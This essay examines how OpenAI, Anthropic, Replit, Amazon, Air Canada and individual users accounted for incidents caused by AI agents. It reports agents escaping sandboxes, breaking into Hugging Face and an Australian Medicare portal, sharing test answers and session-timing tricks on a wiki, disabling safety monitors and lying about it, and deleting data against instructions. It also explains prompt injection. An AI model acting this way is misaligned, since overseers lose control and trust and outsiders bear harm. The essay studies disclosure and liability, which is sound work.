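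Hugging Face bore much of the risk without having agreed to it, as did the people whose exposed credentials the agents used and a customer of another company, Modal, whose application the agents took over as a base for the attack. OpenAI reported that its own customers' data were unaffected. The immediate damage was limited, although Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

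By these standards OpenAI's excuse is weak, although the company was candid about the break-in. Hutchins thought the first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and it did advertise how capable the models were. But the August documents include many unflattering details, and they supply most of the evidence against OpenAI.

### The investigations

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. Booth reports that California and New York make large developers disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said an earlier version would have covered this incident, but lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. But OpenAI probably couldn't have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found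 the address of an OpenAI server in its records.

State officials acted first. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama opened its own investigation on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Axios reported that the state had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Montana and Florida are also looking into the incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

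California began investigating in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, just after reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Members of a Senate subcommittee have also written to Altman with questions (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

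In early November the authorities were still demanding information and had not announced conclusions. Their inquiries matter because the public record has gaps where the excuse is weakest. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or what the people who approved the July restart had been told. A subpoena can obtain emails and messages that a company would be unlikely to put in a technical report.

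*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after the department approved the company's conversion to a for-profit business.

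## The wiki and Medicare incidents: misalignment treated as a research question

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in a day after tracing it to its own agents. Two other incidents from the same summer took much longer to come out. OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board, which the company confirmed only after journalists and outside researchers had found it. Another agent hacked an Australian government website, and the government learned of it twelve weeks later, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI had classed the wiki incident as research and seems to have handled the Australian one as a software flaw. Those classifications largely explain who heard about the incidents and when.

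### A message board on a German wiki

DSEWiki is a website for German software developers that anyone may edit, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. AI agents left roughly 17,000 posts there from 24 May to 22 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

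The agents were taking timed tests that required them to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers. Some tried to work out the random seeds behind the questions (the numbers a computer uses to generate random choices) to predict what came next. Others shared ways to escape their sandboxes. A set of "heartbeat" pages helped agents work out when their sessions were about to end.

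According to Willison's timeline, a moderator began cleaning up the wiki on 2 June, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. On 21 June somebody visited the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would. The posts stopped the next day.

Most of this evidence comes from the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They published their report on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. That denial doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers, and nobody outside the company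 can check either account.

The visit on 21 June is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. It suggests somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki eleven weeks before the company confirmed the incident. It doesn't show how senior the people who knew were, and OpenAI did not say when it found out.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers searching for others. OpenAI either didn't know about the 12 sites or hadn't told the public.

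### What the research label did

OpenAI explained its silence in a post on X. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, adding that it shared findings about misalignment in publications like system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The company had changed its approach in 2026, after misalignment began to have "new types of real-world impact."

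This is a believable description of how the company works. Researchers who notice odd behaviour in a model usually want to know whether it happens again, what causes it and whether other models do it too. They publish when they have an answer, or when the next model comes out. A few months' delay does little harm, and the result is probably more accurate. But a company that finds a security incident has to stop the attack and tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves, before investigating and publishing a full account. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Hugging Face once it knew that its agents were responsible.

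OpenAI said the wiki had looked like another instance of misalignment that it had already documented, in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. That may be scientifically correct, but the moderator of DSEWiki could not have learned from those notes whose agents were filling the site. A system card describes what a model tends to do, but the moderator needed to know what it had done and where. OpenAI seems to have accepted this distinction, since Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying it was "past time" to decide how to share "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

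The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also separates security from behaviour. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do harm, and a specific fix exists. Transluce gives developers advance warning of such flaws and puts most other problems with a model's conduct in a separate category. This is sensible because advance warning helps most when there is something to fix. But the policy classifies flaws in a model, whereas the wiki incident was something that models did to somebody else's website. OpenAI could have treated the tendency as a research question and still written to the moderator.

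OpenAI also disputed that the agents had hacked anything, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. This is fair for the ordinary posts, because the wiki was open to everyone, but less convincing for some of the other conduct. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the researchers' findings that agents may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators and had used anonymity tools to avoid being traced.

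The label may have done more damage inside OpenAI than outside it. Whoever looked at the wiki on 21 June could see agents sharing ways to escape their sandboxes. Two weeks later OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the leaders who had handled the crash of its download service didn't know the agents had a message board there. If someone had reported the wiki as a security incident in June, those leaders would probably have better understood what they were dealing with. This is an inference from the dates, and OpenAI hasn't said who knew what. But treating misbehaviour as a research finding carries a serious risk, because the people running the next test need to know about it before a paper is published.

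### The Medicare portal

On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

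The agent found that it could send instructions through the public reporting page without a password and the server would carry them out. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government also said that no personal information had leaked, but that the agent had retrieved some non-public data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described this data as "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public.

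OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review took nearly two months, which is understandable given its size. OpenAI's decision to wait another four weeks before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, is harder to understand. It sent the email at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep.

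OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), helps explain the choice of inbox. Under the policy, when OpenAI finds a flaw in somebody else's software, it generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure, and it prefers security email addresses. OpenAI's message about a "security vulnerability" fits this policy well. But the policy suits a researcher who notices a flaw and reports it, and OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to get in. The policy also lets OpenAI use another procedure at its discretion, so OpenAI could have telephoned the agency or a minister.

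(The email went out within days of OpenAI's statement that it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. Whether it would have gone out that week without the wiki story is impossible to tell from outside.)

Australia was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email, and officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. A government inquiry will examine, among other things, the security agencies' failure to notice the break-in all summer. But the agency couldn't pass on a warning before receiving it, and OpenAI's part of the delay was about nine times as long as the Australian government's.

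Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notification was also unacceptable (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI's explanation was that "our models took actions we did not intend".

Marles half accepted this. He compared the data to something behind a fairly low fence, and said the agent had climbed the fence although "it wasn't asked to". He called the behaviour misaligned, but also described the incident as a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards and without guardrails in place". The lack of intent was what alarmed him. It may well help OpenAI if the inquiry considers criminal charges, which Albanese said it would. But it has no bearing on the four weeks in August and September when people at OpenAI knew what had happened and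 were deciding what to do.

The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. It plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. It also closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, which it could have done in June if it had known.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. It conceded that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

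Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks that follow the review. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, will take longer and will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties.

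The deadlines therefore mostly apply when nobody outside OpenAI is waiting to hear. The wiki and Medicare incidents would probably both have gone on the slow track. There are good reasons for such cases to take longer, since a company shouldn't publicize a security flaw in a government website before the government has fixed it. OpenAI also says it may issue an early notice before it has finished investigating. Whether the framework would have helped the moderator or Services Australia depends on how often OpenAI issues these early notices.

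If reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who think OpenAI should disclose it can appeal to senior leadership. This would help if junior staff were hiding incidents, but not much if the accusation Reuters reported is true, because the pressure would have come from the people who hear the appeal. The framework is also voluntary, as Forlini points out, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case.

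The first six reports are still useful. In one, a model from the Astra family left itself notes on 27 occasions, including directions to ignore developers' messages. In another, a model searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures it couldn't find. Models also uploaded files to public websites so that they would have something to cite. The earliest upload dates from October 2025, eleven months before the report, which is some evidence that misalignment occurred outside the laboratory before 2026.

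Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, gave Fried and Sabin a more balanced explanation than the company's post on X. He said that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but that "there are also things internally that we can change and improve". OpenAI acknowledged that it had lacked sufficient security controls. Chen also used the unsolved problem as a reason for caution, saying that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at maximum speed. That position is in tension with OpenAI's launch two weeks earlier of GPT-6 Astra, a model the company itself had described as "less monitorable", according to Blumenthal.

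### Agents that switched off their monitors

OpenAI reported two further cases on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was moving a program removed the monitor so that the code would match another version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before deciding that routine instructions allowed them to weaken the safeguards.

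OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents put too much weight on finishing the job. But it said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. This is a good example of a company honestly admitting that it doesn't know, because OpenAI reported the cases in about two weeks and described behaviour that made its newest models look bad. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* adds that the cases affected nobody outside the company.

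The lie is the hardest part to explain as eagerness. An agent that believed it had permission to remove the monitor had no obvious reason to deny removing it. But the agent may simply have described its own work incorrectly, as models often do.

OpenAI doesn't need to settle that question to fix the more practical problem that the agents were able to turn off the monitors. Banks don't need a theory of theft to stop cashiers from editing security camera recordings. OpenAI said it was making monitors harder to disable and would impose stricter requirements. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off, so it had reason to make these changes before October.

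### Anthropic's unintended actions

A similar report that Anthropic published on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts the actions of its model Claude into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

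Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House before publishing its report, whereas OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had written about it. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names the public has to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That judgement may be correct, and Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. But the harm from a wrongly sent sensitive form depends partly on what the recipient does with it, which Anthropic doesn't control.

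The remedies differ more than the admissions. Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The measure is crude, and it makes it harder to learn how Claude behaves on the real web. But a model can't submit a form to a real agency from a computer with no connection to the web, whatever is wrong with its training. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, mainly changes how soon people learn about an incident that has already happened. (OpenAI's requirement that a monitor watch its more capable models, which it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, is closer to what Anthropic did.)

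### Did anyone have to be told?

The European Union came closest to requiring disclosure. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice under the Act that allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

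As The Next Web concludes, the wiki doesn't fit either category well, because several thousand pages of cheating tips on a dormant website are neither a breach nor a serious harm. OpenAI did report the wiki to the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before 4 September, somebody there thought the incident might be more than a research question, but we can infer little from a later report.

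The Medicare breach is a better candidate for the five-day rule, because the agent did run commands on a government server. It is debatable whether the breach was serious, and whether the European rules cover an internal agent that breaks into a computer in Australia. If the rules apply, OpenAI had to report by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The report would have gone to European officials, and the code doesn't require a company to tell the public.

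American law required less, since the California and New York laws apply only to catastrophes. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident. He wants the laws extended because voluntary disclosure depends on the company.

OpenAI had a stronger obligation to answer when asked. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. A company under investigation may have legal reasons for saying little to Congress, but the lack of a reporting standard doesn't justify refusing to answer, because the congressmen had told OpenAI exactly what they wanted to know.

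### No standard, or no notice?

OpenAI's main defence is that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and Chen repeated in September that no industry-wide framework existed. This is largely true. Developers routinely see odd behaviour in training, and if they announced every instance, the public would struggle to find the important ones. Somebody has to decide which instances to report, and a company that sets its own threshold will face criticism whatever it chooses. The Next Web adds that the wiki incident falls into a gap even in the European code.

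But a standard of this kind settles what to tell the public. Whether to tell a website's owner that your agents have been defacing it is a much older and easier question. A builder who floods the flat downstairs tells the residents, whether or not the building trade has agreed on a reporting framework. A year before any of this happened, OpenAI had written down how to contact outsiders about flaws in their software. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation and external reporting, though the wiki incident may not have met its definition of "critical".

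The lack of a standard therefore at least partly excuses OpenAI for not publishing a report on the wiki in June. It doesn't excuse the failure to contact the moderator, who could have used an explanation and perhaps some help. It is almost no excuse in the Medicare case, because breaking into a government server is a security incident by any definition, and OpenAI's own security team recorded it.

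### Foresight and precautions

OpenAI could have foreseen the wiki posts fairly early. By 26 May an internal team had seen agents using a message board inside the company and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI could then reasonably have guessed that agents might write to one another on the internet too. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could have foreseen the Medicare breach, which took place three days before the first known visit to the wiki from its network. The people who could have learned from the wiki incident may not have had the chance yet.

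The wiki incident was also much easier to detect. Thousands of posts to one website that normally gets two edits a year should stand out in any record of outgoing traffic, and Blumenthal asked Altman how OpenAI had missed them. A single agent that breaks into a portal during an ordinary research task is much harder to spot among billions of runs. A later review of the records found the break-in, but a monitor that read the agent's notes as it worked would have had a better chance of stopping it.

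OpenAI could have narrowed both uses. An agent being tested on web research has to read pages but seldom needs to write to them, and many such tests could run on saved copies of websites, though they would be somewhat less realistic. Anthropic evidently decided in October that it could evaluate its models without the live web, at least for a time.

None of the people who bore the risk had agreed to it. The moderator lost time, and Services Australia lost the use of its portal. Patients lost nothing, but OpenAI can't take much credit for this, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data elsewhere. The delay created another risk, because the Medicare portal had a vulnerability for twelve weeks that let anyone send commands to the server. For the last four of those weeks, OpenAI knew about it but the agency that could fix it did not.

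## People and firms using agents that others built

OpenAI trained the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so the company could not blame someone else for the flaw. Most people and companies that use AI, such as law firms, airlines and hobbyists, get the model from a developer. When it fails, they can claim both that nobody knows how to fix the problem and that fixing it was never their job, but fewer of them do so than one might expect.

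### The lawyers who did not know

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had got them from ChatGPT. Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and was "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". He added that he was at fault for not checking.

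Schwartz's excuse was that he didn't know language models make things up. In early 2023 this was believable, at least at first. ChatGPT was a few months old, and Schwartz had heard about it from the press and his family and took it for a "super search engine". In 2025, Google's witness told the Senate that everybody knows language models make things up.

Judge Castel (2023) wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He objected much more to what the lawyers did next. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz, who had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, realised that the court had not found the cases either. He still compiled the excerpts ChatGPT had given him, and his colleague Peter LoDuca swore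 to them without knowing whether they were real. Castel described the legal analysis in *Varghese* as "gibberish", so reading it would have given them reason to doubt it. The lawyers did not begin to tell the truth until 25 May.

Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith over the April filing through "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Sloppy research alone, he wrote, would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. He was harder on LoDuca, who had signed the March filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake decisions.

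Ignorance of a flaw is therefore an excuse only for a limited time, and Schwartz lost it within two weeks. He could have checked a citation on a free website without understanding language models, and he testified that he knew such websites existed. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT answered yes.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides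 small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why, according to Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case. Rivers concluded that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The case is famous for Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself, though the airline doesn't seem to have put it quite like that. Taken literally, its argument would also free it from liability for anything its human staff tell customers on the phone.

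Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada never claimed that the problem was unsolved. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so we can't tell whether a language model made up the policy or somebody typed in a wrong answer. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, but takes the ruling as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. That is slightly too broad, because Moffatt won on the grounds that Air Canada had been negligent, and an airline with good evidence of careful testing might have done better. But Air Canada would still have had to explain why the chatbot didn't quote the page it linked to.

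### Two agents in February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a better claim than almost anyone to the excuse that alignment is unsolved. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, a program that uses language models to carry out tasks on a person's accounts, access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages without approval. She tried to stop it from her phone, first with "do not do that" and later with "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer that hosted it. Futurism quotes a message in which OpenClaw wrote that it would "keep looping until we clear everything old".

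An engineer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she answered in a post that PC Gamer quoted. "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." The agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy inbox", which made her overconfident.

The likely cause was compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task fills that space, the software replaces the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out "wait for my approval", the instruction has no further effect. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the toy one, so the test could not have revealed this problem.

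Yue cited the unsolved alignment problem but still took the blame, perhaps more of it than she deserved. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her a plain "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's developers had built that command into the program. PC Gamer questioned whether the story was real, since she had never tried the word by itself. But few people test a stop command before they need it, and "STOP OPENCLAW" is a clear request. The developers could have made the program respond to that as well.

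The other OpenClaw agent in the news that month, MJ Rathbun, belonged to an anonymous operator who had set it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It submitted a change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh quotes a later statement from the operator at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment", claimed not to know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh, and wrote, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting." The operator also apologised, according to The Decoder.

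The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how mild this was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate trickery. The operator may not have written the whole file, because it included an invitation for the agent to revise it. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 per cent, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. These are the victim's guesses, but he gives detailed evidence for each possibility, including evidence that helps the operator.

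Even if the operator's story is true, it is a poor excuse. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep personal data from leaking. This sensible precaution shows that the operator expected the agent might do damage, but it guarded against harm to the operator, not to Shambaugh. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

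### Replit and Amazon decline the excuse

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where people create software by telling an agent what they want. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, which was false.

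Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. He did not excuse it by saying that no one knows how to make a language model obey every instruction. Over a weekend, Replit began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but not carry it out. But the company did give a familiar explanation, "hallucination", for the agent's false statement about recovery, according to SFist (2025).

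That was a sensible division, because Replit could keep its agent away from live data even though it could not guarantee that the agent would never say anything untrue. The speed of the repair also reflects badly on Replit, which could presumably have made it before the incident. Masad had a commercial reason to be frank, since Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", a phrase quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He could hardly promise customers safety while telling them that deleted databases were an unsolved problem in the field. Lemkin praised the "mega improvements" and kept using the product.

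Amazon also did not cite unsolved alignment, but it blamed the user. In December 2025 its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change part of its cloud service. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" the environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. When the *Financial Times* reported this, Amazon published what GeekWire called "an unusually pointed public rebuttal". It attributed the outage to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said that AI was not the cause. It added that the outage had affected one service, a tool for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

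Amazon called the outage user error, and the user was an Amazon engineer. The company therefore accepted blame as an employer of engineers but avoided it as a seller of AI agents. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, and its leadership had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use within the company, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo also thought the company was being defensive about its product.

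Amazon's explanation is still partly right. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's usual requirement for a second person's approval did not apply. Without those permissions, Kiro could not have deleted anything important, however bad its judgement.

But Amazon went too far when it also claimed that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. An ordinary script deletes what somebody told it to delete, whereas Kiro apparently decided that deletion was a good way to make a repair. A customer considering buying Kiro would want to know that. Blaming the user doesn't clear Amazon either, because it made peer review mandatory only after the outage.

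A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after problems with Amazon's shopping website and app. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. They may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

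### How responsibility passes down the chain

At least three parties were behind Yue's agent: the company that trained the model, the developers of OpenClaw, and Yue. A weakness called prompt injection shows how responsibility shifts between such parties. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The model receives that material and its user's instructions as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey. Tom's Hardware reports that many readers warned Yue about this. One malicious message in her inbox might have given a stranger access to every service she had connected.

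Suppose an agent's manual says that nobody has solved prompt injection, and advises users to connect few accounts and approve important actions themselves. The warning shows that the developer knew about the risk. A company that read the manual and still connected the agent to its customer records knew about it too.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider how American law might apply here. As in the suicide cases against OpenAI, much depends on whether a court treats the agent as a product or a service, and agents have features of both. If it is a product, an injured person can sue anyone in the supply chain. The person or firm that delegates a task can itself be negligent by choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. The manual's warning would make either kind of negligence easier to prove.

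Gabison and Xian also discuss the economic principle that whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost should be liable for it. They think this often favours holding the developer liable, because users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, let alone repair it. Developers reply that they can't foresee every use and don't want to be liable for all of them. The principle can also divide responsibility between developer and user. For example, only the developer can make the model harder to fool, but the user is often better placed to decide whether to give it the password to the company's bank account.

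Once the law makes clear who is liable, a developer and its customers can settle by contract which of them pays. Such a contract doesn't bind Shambaugh, who never signed one. A published warning doesn't bind outsiders either, and the same is true of disclaimers in defamation cases.

People must also be able to follow a warning while using the product for its advertised purpose. Ahmed notes that the first promise on OpenClaw's website is that it "clears your inbox". An agent that clears an inbox has to read messages from strangers, so warning people in the manual to keep it away from untrusted text would amount to telling them not to use it. Advice to let the agent sort messages but not delete or send them is much more useful. The developer could also make that the default setting, which would protect people who never open the manual.

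### What can an ordinary user know and control?

By 2026 most users could be expected to know that AI makes mistakes. They are much less likely to know that a long task can push their instructions out of the model's context, a problem that caught even an alignment researcher unprepared. They also can't easily find out how well anyone has tested an agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay (Huang, 2026), cites an index of 30 leading agents, of which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no testing by outsiders.

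Control over an agent depends largely on whether a limit is an instruction or a permission. Lemkin's message in capital letters and Yue's request for confirmation were both instructions, which a model usually follows. A permission is a setting outside the model, so the agent can't bypass it merely by overlooking it.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as something to clean up. It erased the site and a database holding years of course material, which he later recovered with help from Amazon's support staff. Nolan explains that Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their approval. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes alone.

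Lemkin had fewer options, because Replit introduced its planning mode and automatic separation of databases only after he had lost his data. He could have kept his own backup. He might also have questioned the agent's claim that the data were lost, which he told Fortune he would do next time. But checking Replit's documentation might not have settled whether he could recover them. A passage that The Stack quotes, apparently from that documentation, says that restoring an earlier version includes "any database changes", but also that it affects the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a live database.

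Afterwards Lemkin advised anyone using agents to "100% understand what data they can touch". This is good advice for a software company, but it is a lot to ask of Replit's other customers, since Replit says it makes programming "accessible to everyone, entirely through natural language". A firm that sells to people who can't program should not rely on them to take a precaution that only programmers know about.

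Huang doubts that asking for approval is enough, because a user can approve forty-seven separate steps without seeing where they lead. The Matplotlib agent is a fairly good example. Its operator had set it up to read about software projects, write posts and publish them, and it did harm by reading about one person, writing about them and publishing the result. Huang's point applies less well to Replit and Kiro, because a simple rule can block an agent from deleting a live database, and Replit's fix did roughly that.

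Almost everyone in these cases could have tried the agent on something less valuable first. Yue did, but she could then have tried it on a copy of her real inbox. Amazon could have tested Kiro's repair outside the live system. Schwartz was the only one with a court deadline, and he had already obtained an extra month.

Yue and Grigorev lost their own data and called it their own mistake. Lemkin also lost his own data, but he blamed Replit's agent for ignoring his orders. In the cases that hurt a client, a customer or a stranger, one user said the source had "revealed itself to be unreliable", an airline said it was not liable for its chatbot, and an agent's operator said they did not know why it had acted as it did. These cases are too few to prove much, and people may find it easier to be candid when nobody can sue them.

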